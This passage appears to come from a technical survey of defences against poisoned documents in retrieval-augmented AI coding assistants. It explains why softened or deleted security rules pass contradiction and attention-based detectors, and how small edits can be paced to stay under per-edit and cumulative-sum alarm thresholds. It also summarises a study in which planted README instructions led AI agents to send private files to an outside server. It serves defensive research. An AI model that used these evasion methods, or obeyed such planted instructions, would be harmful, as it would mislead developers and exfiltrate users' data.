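It turns the five results into shares that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, as in the example above. A linear classifier, which adds up its weighted inputs, receives this entropy along with the variance and similar measures for individual tokens. Ren and colleagues trained the classifier on clean sets and on sets where they had replaced two of the five documents with PoisonedRAG texts.

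| Question set | Poisoned sample scores higher than a clean one | The same, with one answer instead of ten | F1, D-SCAN | F1, Qwen2.5-7B asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 93% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| Musique | 91% | 88% | 84% | 83% |

Half the samples were poisoned, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. D-SCAN does clearly better than this, but barely better than asking a small language model whether the documents are poisoned. Ren and colleagues conclude that attention across documents matters more than attention to individual tokens. Their results support this on 2Wiki and, narrowly, on Musique, but on HotpotQA, leaving out the token measures hurt detection more than leaving out the cross-document measures.

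All three sets consist of questions that require combining facts from several documents. When the model answers such a question from clean documents, its attention should be spread across them, so concentrated attention stands out. The test therefore contains few questions with a single relevant document, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

More planted documents can also hide the signal. If two planted documents each get 35% of the attention and the other three get 10% each, the entropy is 1.43 instead of 1.23. If all five are planted, as in the main PoisonedRAG experiment, the attention may be evenly spread again and the entropy may be close to its maximum. Choudhary and colleagues make the same point about their filter, which they designed for attackers who control less than half of the retrieved set.

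Ren and colleagues also report that D-SCAN's detection rate is high even for attacks that fail to change the answer, though it is higher for successful ones. They show this in a chart without stating the rates. Detecting failed attacks would be valuable to an operator because a text that fails on one question may succeed on a differently worded one.

The result is plausible, since a model can attend to a passage without giving the answer it supports, but it conflicts somewhat with the reasoning behind the AV Filter. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the extra attention largely to words that match the false answer. If the model gives the true answer, much of that attention should move to the genuine passages. Choudhary and colleagues also measured detection only on successful attacks.

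D-SCAN may be responding to a style of writing rather than to poison. PoisonedRAG texts are short and answer the question directly, and any passage like that could attract attention whether its claim is true or false. Ren and colleagues compare poisoned sets only with untouched ones. A better control would replace the same two documents with true passages written in the same style. If D-SCAN flagged those too, its success on failed attacks would show that it recognises the style. They also did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

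### Activation patterns

RevPRAG (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate as it processes a text, to predict whether its answer will be poisoned. It records the activations in every layer for the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the question and all the documents but hasn't written anything. A neural network learns to place recordings with the same label, poisoned or not, close together and those with different labels far apart. To classify a new case, RevPRAG gives it the label of the closest of about 100 labelled examples.

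Across three question sets and five models, from GPT2-XL to Llama 3 8B, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers. The false alarm rate was mostly around 1% or 2% but reached 7% in one case. RevPRAG still caught at least 97% when only one of five texts was planted. The check itself takes about two milliseconds, compared with 15 seconds for the Evaluation Agent.

These rates come from cases that are easier to separate than those a real system would encounter. Tan and colleagues put a case in the poisoned class only if the model gave the attacker's answer, and in the clean class only if it retrieved accurate documents and answered correctly. They left out failed attacks and wrong answers that no attack caused. When Ren and colleagues tested RevPRAG on their own samples, it scored the poisoned sample higher than the clean one in only 71% to 75% of pairs. Their samples included failed attacks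 and different question sets, so the drop probably has more than one cause. A network trained on one attack may also fail to detect a new one, and Tan and colleagues suggest collecting new examples and retraining when that happens.

### Detectors for closed models

Many companies use a model through an API that returns the text of the answer and sometimes the probabilities of its tokens, but not the model's attention weights or activations.

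| Method | What it needs from the model that answers |
|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, FilterRAG | Nothing, because a separate model can do the scoring |
| Clustering in TrustRAG, RAGDefender and SeCon-RAG | Nothing |
| Levi's detector | The output text, plus token probabilities for TokenSAR |
| AV Filter | Attention weights, or an open model as a substitute |
| D-SCAN | Attention weights |
| RevPRAG | Activations |

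For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues gave the same passages to Mistral-7B and used its attention instead. This reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on the multiple-choice questions from 25% to 7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 66% to 60%. D-SCAN might also work with a substitute model, although Ren and colleagues did not test this. RevPRAG is less likely to, because it classifies the state of the model that is about to answer. A provider could run RevPRAG for its customers, as Tan and colleagues propose.

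### One softened sentence

None of these tests used weakened guidance, so we can only infer what each signal would show for it. For example, an attacker might change "Use Argon2id" to "Consider Argon2id" in the genuine password rule and leave the rest alone.

The edit would barely change perplexity. Even if the new word were ten times less likely than the old one, the perplexity of a 100-token passage would rise by only 2.3%, and "consider" is not unusual in advice. The Freq-Density score in the earlier example would stay at 6/20, because the edit changes neither the matching words nor the number of distinct words. Adding an exception would lower the score slightly by introducing new words.

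Clustering would have no new group to find, and the filter would keep or remove the edited passage together with any copies of the rule. Levi's detector would compare a summary containing "consider" with summaries of clean documents, and a summary could easily leave out such a small difference. If the operator collected the reference documents after the edit, the weakened rule would already count as normal.

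The attention measures should also stay about the same. The model answers from the passage before and after the edit, so a passage that stood out afterwards would probably have stood out before. The AV Filter is also designed on the assumption that the attacker wants particular words in the answer. Softening the wording is similar to style manipulation, and Choudhary and colleagues say the filter's effect on attacks of that kind is unexplored.

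RevPRAG's performance on subtly weakened content is the hardest to predict. Tan and colleagues tested it on GARAG, an attack that makes small changes such as typing errors to existing documents, and it caught 96% to 98% of the resulting poisoned answers. But those were still the attacker's answers, and they differed from the correct ones. An answer that recommends Argon2id a little less firmly is still mostly correct, and the network was trained on no examples of such answers in either class.

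## Why weakened advice passes the checks

A contradiction check flags texts that cannot both be true. When an attacker makes a rule less strict, the new text usually follows from the old one, so even a perfect checker would find no contradiction between the altered rule and a genuine copy.

### Four ways to make a rule demand less

The table uses a slightly longer version of the password rule: "Every application must hash passwords with Argon2id, using at least 19 MiB of memory. Applications must never write passwords to a log file." It shows one edit of each kind and the labels that a correct NLI model should return.

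| Edit | Altered text | Original as premise, altered text as hypothesis | Altered text as premise, original as hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the obligation | "must hash" becomes "should hash" or "may hash" | Entailment | Neutral |
| Add an exception | "Every application except internal tools must hash..." | Entailment | Neutral |
| Lower a number | "at least 9 MiB" | Entailment | Neutral |
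| Delete the warning | The sentence about log files is gone | Entailment | Neutral |

A rule that requires Argon2id also recommends and allows it, so the original entails both softer versions. The label from a softer version to the original is neutral, because a developer who may use Argon2id doesn't have to.

The exception works in a similar way. A rule for every application covers every application that isn't an internal tool, but nobody can infer the original from the edited rule, because it no longer mentions internal tools. If the attacker writes "Internal tools need not use Argon2id", the new sentence denies part of the original, so the right label is contradiction. The attacker can avoid that label by narrowing the rule without mentioning the exempt group.

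Software that uses at least 19 MiB also uses at least 9 MiB, but software that uses only 9 MiB satisfies just the new rule. Because OWASP gives its figure as a minimum, changing 19 to 9 doesn't create a contradiction, as it would if the rule said "exactly 19". The original warning made two statements, which together entail each one separately, so the remaining statement still follows from the original even though it doesn't mention log files.

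### Why "must" supports "may"

The first row of the table depends on a result from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the most studied system, standard deontic logic. Write Op for "it is obligatory that p" and Pp for "it is permissible that p". Something is permissible if its opposite isn't obligatory:

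Pp = ¬O¬p

The system also assumes that obligations never conflict, so if p is obligatory, its opposite is not:

Op → ¬O¬p

The right-hand side is the definition of Pp, which gives Op → Pp.

The same result is easier to see if we consider every possible application that complies with the rules. A practice is obligatory if all of these applications follow it, and permitted if at least one does. The system assumes that at least one compliant application is possible. So if all compliant applications use Argon2id, at least one does, and both "must use Argon2id" and "may use Argon2id" are true.

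A second rule of the system covers the number and the warning. If p implies q, then Op implies Oq. Using 19 MiB implies using at least 9 MiB, so an obligation to use 19 MiB implies an obligation to use at least 9 MiB.

This rule also leads to Ross's paradox. Since "p" implies "p or q", an obligation to use Argon2id implies an obligation to use Argon2id or MD5, a fast and long-obsolete hash. If an attacker adds "or MD5" to the requirement, the new sentence follows from the original in standard deontic logic. Most readers would object that the new sentence offers a choice the original didn't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the system's axioms are contestable.

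They could object to "may" on similar grounds. In ordinary English, "you may use Argon2id" often suggests that you may also choose not to. Deontic logic calls an action optional if neither it nor its opposite is obligatory, so "optional" contradicts "obligatory". Some technical documents explicitly adopt this stronger meaning. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines terms that many internet standards use: MUST is an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows for valid reasons to ignore an item, and MAY means "truly optional". In a standard that follows these definitions, changing MUST to MAY produces a real contradiction, and a checker that applied them could report it. But OWASP's password rule is a plain imperative, and softening "use" to "consider" doesn't involve any of the defined words.

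NLI models don't apply either reading consistently. The model in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) labelled many pairs of "shall" and "may" clauses as entailment in both directions, although it gave higher scores when "shall" was in the premise. By contrast, GPT-4o in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) was told that a person must look after their health and did not infer that the person can choose to do so, because it interpreted "can choose to" as making the action optional. The benchmark counts that inference as valid, but GPT-4o's interpretation would be more useful for a contradiction check. An operator can't rely on it, since an attacker can pick whichever soft wording the model doesn't flag.

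Word choice also affects the model that writes the answer. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) asked language models whether sentences expressed an obligation. In a set about duties, most models said yes for fewer than half of the sentences when they lacked words such as "must", and most said yes for over 90% when those words were included. So an edit that removes "must" may well weaken the advice in the answer too, although that experiment didn't involve retrieval.

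### Testing entailment in both directions

The last two columns of the table suggest a better test, which is to run the NLI model twice, once with the original as the premise and once with the altered text as the premise. If both runs return entailment, the texts contain the same requirements. If only the original entails the altered text, the edit removed something, and if only the altered text entails the original, the edit added something. If neither entails the other, the edit changed the content in some other way.

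All four kinds of weakening produce the second result, so in principle this two-way test catches them all. It requires a trustworthy copy of the original, which a later section discusses, and an NLI model that is accurate in the reverse direction. The contract model tends to score "shall" and "may" as entailing each other, so with that model a softened obligation would look like a harmless rewording.

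A more basic problem is that honest summaries also lose content. "Hash passwords with Argon2id" is a fair summary of the full rule, but the rule entails the summary and not the reverse, so the two-way test can't distinguish the summary from an attacker's deletion.

This would happen constantly in a RAG system, because retrieved passages cover the same subject at different lengths. A quick-start guide, for example, nearly always contains less than the reference manual. Splitting documents into passages also causes it when a rule and its warning end up in different passages. A test that compared retrieved passages in this way would raise a false alarm on most healthy corpora.

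*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many false alarms the reverse half of the two-way test would raise. The study looked at notes that AI software drafts from conversations between doctors and patients. One method listed about 62 facts from each conversation and checked whether the note covered every one, which is roughly the reverse half of the test with the conversation in place of the original rule. It flagged 98.7% of the notes that had nothing wrong with them, because no sensible note records everything that was said.

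The method's underlying score still carried some information. With the threshold moved so that the method flagged 10% of good notes, it flagged 21% of the notes from which the researchers had removed a fact. A more careful version first discarded unsupported and duplicate facts, then graded the rest by how much their loss would matter. It flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the good ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check each one, with room to reason, flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the good ones.

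These are the best results Fox and colleagues report, yet most omissions still went undetected. The researchers set both thresholds after seeing the results, and none of the thresholds carried over to notes from commercial products. The lead author works at Composo, which sells evaluation software, though such weak results would do little to promote it.

An operator of a coding assistant could apply the same idea by listing the parts of a rule that any rewrite must keep, such as its thresholds, prohibitions and scope. A summary could then omit an explanation but not the 19 MiB memory minimum. This check would also flag the honest summary above, which may be useful because, regardless of who shortened the rule, a developer who reads only "Hash passwords with Argon2id" could end up with too little memory.

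Softer wording can also appear without an attacker or a summary. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated text uses "must", "should" and "have to" less than contemporary human writers do. The exception was "need to", which models used at least as often as people did in instructions and answers to questions. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and it mostly concerns how models write rather than how they rewrite existing rules. But if a company has a model tidy up its documentation before indexing it, some rules may come out softer, and a two-way test would flag them along with the rules an attacker had weakened.

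### A deleted warning leaves no sentence to check

Deletion is the hardest of the four edits to detect from the altered text. A checker tests each sentence in the passage against other texts. After an attacker deletes the sentence about log files, every remaining sentence is genuine and passes. Nothing left in the passage would lead the checker to test the claim "Applications must never write passwords to a log file".

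Language models have trouble identifying missing text even when they have both versions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then having them list the missing lines. On GitHub pull requests, the best F1 score was 40%. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they retested all scored at least 86% on pull requests.

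Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for an operator trying to catch one deleted warning. Fu and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention mechanism cannot attend to text that is absent. When they put a visible marker at each gap, scores rose by about 36% on average. The models tested are over a year old. The benchmark is evidence about how well language models work as reviewers, but anyone with both versions of a text could find every missing line with an ordinary file-comparison program.

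A model reviewing a poisoned passage usually has no original to compare it with. The medical notes are closer to this situation, because the model has to work out from a long conversation what the note should contain. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and had eight versions of a judge, all built on the same GPT-family model, score them. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

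Asking the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. The yes/no judges with that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Repeated voting and automatic rewriting of the prompt didn't produce a usable detector either. Omissions were especially hard to catch when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Security pages often repeat their main points in a summary box, so an attacker might avoid detection by deleting the detailed warning and leaving the summary.

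Newer and larger models don't seem to have solved this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers with some correct entries missing. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered the missing entries only 10% to 15% of the time, although they readily proposed additions to lists that were already complete. GPT-5.1 proposed more, but its detection rate for real gaps was no higher than its false alarm rate, though it did detect wrongly added entries.

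In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took written explanations of moral judgements about images, either removed a step or introduced a contradiction, and compared how well people and models detected the errors. Human readers caught 69% of the contradictions and 39% of the omissions, and they wrongly reported an error in 15.5% of the clean explanations. Models that can process images detected contradictions with high accuracy but, like people, were far less reliable on omissions.

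A human reviewer may therefore miss a deleted warning too, although the people in that study had no special expertise and each saw only one explanation. A security engineer who knows that password rules normally mention log files has a better chance of noticing when a rule omits them.

News previews can also mislead when the headline and picture leave out context. The system in *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) had to detect such an omission, explain it and repair the headline. It succeeded in 41% of cases when it could rewrite freely and 36% when it could make only small edits. The paper attributes most of the failures to the detection step.

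### Forty secure-coding rules

Giri and colleagues tested their Evaluation Agent on weakened security advice directly. They wrote 40 short rules based on the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main risks to web applications, and on the CWE. With the same procedure as on TruthfulQA and 30% of the rules altered, the 40 questions produced 80 samples, 12 of them poisoned and 68 clean. Their reported percentages correspond to these counts:

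| Kind of edit | Caught, out of 12 | Recall (95% Wilson interval) | False alarms, out of 68 | Mean trust gap, clean minus poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | 12 | 100% (76–100%) | 2 | 0.54 |
| Appended contradiction | 0 | 0% (0–24%) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Subtle manipulation | 0 | 0% (0–24%) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Entity swap | 7 | 58% (32–81%) | 17 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 1 | 8% (1–35%) | 0 | 0.16 |

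The agent caught none of the 12 subtly manipulated samples, as the entailment argument would predict, but 12 samples are too few to show that it never catches them. When an agent catches nothing, the Wilson interval, a standard range estimate for a proportion based on few cases, has an upper limit of z²/(n + z²). With n = 12 and z = 1.96, that is 3.84/15.84, or 24%. An agent that catches nearly one weakened rule in four could still have produced this result. On TruthfulQA, the tested agent caught 3 of 15, which is compatible with the same underlying rate.

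Failure to retrieve the altered rules does not explain the misses either. Each rule began with the question that the developer asked, and the agent must have received the passages with injected instructions because it caught all 12. Weakening a rule is a smaller edit than injecting an instruction, so it would have changed the passage's ranking even less.

The agent caught 7 entity swaps here, compared with none on TruthfulQA. Giri and colleagues explain that changing an identifier or a value in structured guidance makes it inconsistent with other documents. But the agent also raised 17 false alarms, so 71% of its alarms were wrong. Its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 85% for a detector that never raised an alarm.

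The 17 false alarms probably came almost entirely from the 28 clean rules that shared a corpus with altered ones. The other 40 clean samples used the unaltered corpus, and the agent raised no false alarms on them in the runs with contradictions, subtle manipulation or mixed edits. If all 17 came from the 28, the agent flagged 61% of those clean rules and 58% of the altered ones (7 of 12), so it could tell that something in the corpus was wrong but not which rule.

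Giri and colleagues describe this kind of spillover as correct from a security standpoint, because a clean question did retrieve poisoned neighbours. An operator would still have to read through all the rules. The signal may also depend on many swaps at once. In the mixed run, where the software assigned the four kinds of edit at random, about three of the 12 altered rules should have been swaps and another three injections. The agent caught only one rule and raised no false alarms. Chance in the random assignment could explain part of that, but an attacker who changes a single number in a single rule probably wouldn't trigger the alarms seen with 12 swaps.

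### A limit of the signals or of this detector

Giri and colleagues call the poor results on entity swaps and subtle manipulation an "architectural limit, not a tuning failure". They argue that these edits leave no detectable signs on the surface of the text, and that a system would need outside knowledge to find them.

A detector that reads only the text cannot always tell weakened advice from honest advice. Suppose someone honestly writes "Consider Argon2id for passwords" in one company's wiki, and an attacker changes another company's wiki to exactly the same words. The detector must give both passages the same verdict, whatever its threshold. Moving the threshold would probably have achieved little in this test either, because the trust gap for subtle manipulation was just 0.07.

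The appended contradictions don't fit the explanation. Those edits left the genuine rule in place, so the passage contained both the rule and its contradiction. The agent had caught 8 of 15 such edits on TruthfulQA. The drop to 0 of 12 is too large to be chance, and more likely reflects the detector or the wording of these sentences. The average trust score did fall by 0.16, so a higher threshold might have caught some of them, but it is unknown how many false alarms it would have raised.

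The agent's old NLI model, which couldn't distinguish unrelated text from real contradictions, is a likely cause. Replacing it should help detect appended contradictions, but not a rule weakened to require less, because a better model would correctly find no contradiction.

The edits limit what the test can establish, because software made them by rule in a single set of 40 paraphrased recommendations, and a skilled attacker would write less predictable ones. Giri and colleagues describe the undetected advice as presenting an insecure practice as acceptable. A large language model might flag such a sentence without the original to compare, because its training data includes a lot about password storage, but they didn't test this. That training would be less useful against an edit that changes 19 MiB back to OWASP's earlier figure of 15.

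Tests of newer models on small changes in strength give mixed results. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) took edited texts that two language models had approved as keeping the original meaning, then added one more change that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. One of the two, gpt-oss-120b, approved 58% to 68% of these changes, but it had also written them, which may have raised its approval rate. When a Qwen model had to approve them as well, at most 18% passed.

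That is much better than the Evaluation Agent's result, and it suggests that a detector with the original text and two different models can catch most changes in strength. However, on a set of human-edited restaurant reviews, the same pair of judges rejected half of the edits that human raters considered correct. A documentation team that received false alarms at that rate would soon start ignoring the detector.

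Models can overlook a single word that reverses a task. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed "max" to "min" in programming requests, and only 54% of the generated answers reflected the change. The reasoning versions of the models were less sensitive to it than the ordinary versions. This insensitivity could hinder an attacker, because an assistant that ignores one changed word may keep recommending what it learned in training, but it also makes a model poor at reviewing edited rules.

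Adding a fact-checking model won't help if it takes its evidence from the same altered documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged English claims correctly 80% of the time with sound evidence. When the researchers removed important evidence at a level of 40%, the model was less able to judge the claims, and its accuracy fell to 56%. Misleading edits at the same level usually led it to the wrong verdict and lowered its accuracy to 22%.

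## Weakening spread over many small edits

An attacker can also weaken a rule gradually, through a series of edits that each look minor. Wikis and software projects usually show reviewers how a proposed version differs from the current one. Each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so a reviewer who relies on these comparisons never checks the tenth version against the first. Maintainers who merge pages within hours, as some did at Context Hub, are unlikely to look further back.

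Automated reviewers can have the same blind spot. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a copy of a repository, one proposed change and its accompanying message. The agent has to report any vulnerability the change introduces without seeing the repository's history. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent understands a change, but in practice an agent without access to the history couldn't tell that nine earlier edits had weakened the same rule.

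### Ten edits that each pass

Suppose an operator scores the strength of a password rule from 0 to 1, and the original version scores 1. Software raises an alarm when a single edit lowers the score by more than 0.10. An attacker makes ten edits that each lower it by 0.04. One changes "must" to "should", another adds "where practical", a third exempts prototypes, and a later one extends the exemption to internal tools. None of the ten edits triggers the alarm, but together they lower the score to 0.60.

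Write sₙ for the score after edit n and xₙ = sₙ₋₁ − sₙ for the strength lost in that edit. The total loss is

s₀ − s₁₀ = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ = 10 × 0.04 = 0.40

The alarm tests each x separately and never the sum, so with this limit, ten edits of exactly 0.10 could remove all of the rule's strength without triggering it.

The numbers are invented for illustration. Giri and colleagues altered each coding rule only once, and none of the other studies in earlier sections weakened a retrieved document through a series of edits. These results therefore don't show how well a real detector would catch weakening spread over ten small edits.

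A contradiction check would miss the change even if it compared the last version with the first. If each version entails the next, the first also entails the last, so a correct NLI model would find no contradiction between them, even after ten edits.

The result also depends on how often the operator refreshes the index. If the attacker makes one edit a week and the operator refreshes the index every four weeks, the software compares versions that differ by 0.16 and raises an alarm. An attacker who knew the schedule could keep the difference to 0.08 by making only two edits between refreshes.

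### Boiling-frog attacks on traffic monitors

The same problem came up years earlier in software that monitors network traffic. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that learns what normal traffic on a large network looks like. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the traffic data vary most, and it raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside them. On Abilene, a network with 12 main nodes, four directions captured most of the variation.

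Traffic patterns change, so the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged. An attacker planning a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, can send extra traffic along the same route in the weeks before. The detector learns to treat any extra traffic it didn't flag as normal, and the attacker sends a little more the following week. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the Boiling Frog method, after the folk tale that a frog can be boiled by heating the water slowly.

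Before any poisoning, 3.67% of the simulated denial-of-service attacks escaped detection. After the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week for three weeks, 50% escaped. With increases of 15% a week, more than 70% escaped.

An attacker who did all the poisoning in one week needed to increase traffic by roughly 18% to reach the same 50%. Three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the gradual attack apparently needed only slightly less added traffic. Its main advantage was that the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic at growth rates of 5% or less. At 15%, the detector rejected much more at first, but after a month its training data contained so much poison that the rejection rate fell to the same level.

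The multi-week test used simulated traffic because the real six-month recording varied too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That seems right, but the exact rates may not apply to a real network.

In an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported that modelling normal traffic in more detail, by using more principal components, gave no useful protection. The defence in the 2009 paper replaced the variance with a measure of spread based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can hardly move, and poisoning then had little effect. An operator could similarly use the median strength of several independent copies of a rule, where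 such copies exist.

A second group found a related weakness at about the same time. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), first presented in September 2009, describes the limits of anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which predict delays between computers.

Comparing a document with its last accepted version has the same flaw as weekly retraining, because whatever passes one check becomes the baseline for the next.

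### Two ways to measure the total change

The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with the approved version, a stored copy that a responsible person has reviewed. After ten edits, this comparison shows the whole loss of 0.40. A later section covers how to sign and pin the approved copy.

The other remedy is a cumulative sum, a test from industrial quality control. The software keeps a running total S, which starts at 0, and updates it after each edit:

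S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the strength lost in the edit, and k is an allowance for the loss expected from ordinary editing, such as an honest writer trimming a sentence. The software raises an alarm when S rises above a limit h. Taking the maximum with 0 stops harmless edits from pushing S below 0, which would offset an attacker's later edits.

The table shows both remedies applied to the ten edits, with k = 0.01 and h = 0.15. The comparison with the approved version uses the same limit of 0.10 that failed on single edits.

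| After edit | Loss since last version | Loss since approved version | Cumulative sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 (alarm) | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18 (alarm) |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

S grows by 0.03 per edit. It equals the limit after the fifth edit and exceeds it after the sixth, when the rule's score has already fallen by 0.24. The comparison with the approved version is faster here, but someone has to keep that version up to date. The cumulative sum needs only a record of how much each edit changed the score.

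An attacker who knows about the cumulative sum can slow down:

| Strength lost per edit | Cumulative sum fires at | Lost by then | Approved version fires at | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Edit 2 | 0.18 | Edit 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.04 | Edit 6 | 0.24 | Edit 3 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | Edit 16 | 0.32 | Edit 6 | 0.12 |
| 0.015 | Edit 31 | 0.465 | Edit 7 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | Never | No limit | Edit 11 | 0.11 |

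If each edit removes 0.01, the loss equals the allowance k and S stays at 0, so forty such edits would remove 0.40 without an alarm. Reducing k to 0 would catch them, but then the losses from honest edits would add up too. If honest edits removed 0.005 each, the 31st would set off the alarm.

Tests that accumulate evidence also take time, and the damage may be done before they raise an alarm. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) measured this with simulated robots whose conditions drifted gradually. The detectors never caught drift below a certain level. At intermediate levels, a one-legged robot called Hopper fell within about 30 steps, before the detectors had the roughly 50 steps of data they needed. Hopper is fragile and fell about half the time even with almost no drift, and documents are very different from robots. But the example has a similar delay, since an assistant could have written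 code from five weakened versions of the rule before the cumulative sum raised an alarm.

Dates offer a third basis for comparison. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) uses the dates of training data to describe an attack by its earliness (how far in advance it began) and its duration. An operator could apply the idea to documents by comparing a page with its version from six months ago. If the attack began after that, the old version is clean and the comparison shows all of the weakening. It would show only part of the weakening if the attack began earlier.

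### When the approved version is out of date

An approved version becomes a worse standard for comparison as genuine advice changes. If a company approved its copy of the password rule when OWASP's minimum was still 15 MiB and never updated it, an attacker could lower the current page from 19 MiB to 15, and comparing the page with the approved copy would show no loss.

Someone therefore has to renew the approved version, and that can bring back the original problem. If a busy reviewer approves the current page after every two edits, the software never finds a difference larger than 0.08. Renewal helps only if the reviewer compares the new text with the old approved version and can explain each difference.

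Official advice can also become less strict for good reasons. Many organisations used to make employees change their passwords every few months. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised against routine changes, because people who expect to replace a password soon tend to choose a weaker one and alter it in predictable ways. NIST's 2025 revision strengthened this advice from "should not" to "shall not".

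A company following NIST's advice would delete "Change your password every 90 days" from its rules. Most scoring methods would count a deleted requirement as a loss, so either remedy could raise a false alarm. NIST still requires a password change when there is evidence of a compromise, but an attacker could delete that requirement along with the 90-day rule and cite NIST's update as the reason for both deletions.

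### Scoring the strength of a rule

Both remedies require software to express the strength of a rule as a number, and there is no agreed way to do this. It isn't clear whether changing "must" to "should" weakens a rule more than lowering the required memory from 19 MiB to 15 MiB. An exception for internal tools might affect two programs or two hundred, depending on the company.

It is hard to score how much an edit weakens a rule, even when the rule is numeric. OWASP lists several equally strong password-hashing settings, and a score based only on memory would show a large loss if a company switched to one with less memory and more iterations. The distance between embeddings is easy to calculate, but it mostly reflects changes in subject or wording. Rewording a rule more politely could move its embedding further than cutting the memory from 19 MiB to 9 MiB.

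A single score also lets an attacker hide a weakened requirement by making another part of the rule stricter. Suppose they alternate between weakening the memory requirement by 0.04 and adding strict but pointless advice about password length that offsets the change. The approved and current versions would have nearly the same score, and S would never rise above 0.03. Separate scores for thresholds, prohibitions and exceptions would prevent this particular attack, but each would produce its own false alarms.

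### What human reviewers noticed

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice malicious instructions that software misses. They used ReadSecBench, a collection of 500 README files (the introductory pages of software projects) in which they had planted instructions that led an AI agent to send private files to an outside server while it installed the software.

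Fifteen people from a European university, all with experience with README files, each reviewed three of the altered pages. None identified the planted instruction. Reviewers noted nothing abnormal in 24 of the 45 reviews, mentioned only grammar or awkward wording in 18, and expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate in three.

Kao and colleagues asked the participants to mark sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. They didn't mention security, because they wanted to know what people notice in an ordinary review. A security engineer looking for an attack might do much better. With only 15 participants, even a true detection rate of about 20% could have produced this result.

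The study tested injection, so it is only indirect evidence about weakened guidance. Weakening may be harder to spot, because a planted instruction is new text with a separate purpose, while a softened rule contains little that looks out of place. The participants also read whole pages. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines would have less text to search, but would be less likely to notice ten changes that add up.

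Kao and colleagues also tested automated detectors on clean and altered files. One rule-based scanner flagged 90% of each. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 both flagged 90% of the files that contained a planted instruction and none of the clean ones. When the instruction was on a linked page, however, GPT-4o flagged only 30% of the files and o3 only 10%. All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten files of each kind. If so, zero false alarms could still mean a true false-alarm rate of up to 28%.

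### Nine real alarms among five hundred

When malicious edits are rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones, as they do with rare poisoned documents. Suppose a documentation site receives 10,000 edits, 10 of them malicious, and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, the detector will flag 9 malicious edits and about 500 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
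| Malicious edits (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Honest edits (9,990) | About 500 | About 9,490 |

Only 9 of about 509 alarms are real, so precision is 1.8%. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, finding those nine takes about 42 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

A recall of 90% is also optimistic for gradual weakening, since each edit changes so little. But if the ten malicious edits are all steps in one attack, the operator needs to catch only one of them and then read the page's history. With a recall of 20% per edit, the chance of flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if the detector's errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that misses one softened phrase is likely to miss the next. The reviewer would also have to recognise the real alarm among hundreds of others, even though it shows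 only a slightly softer sentence.

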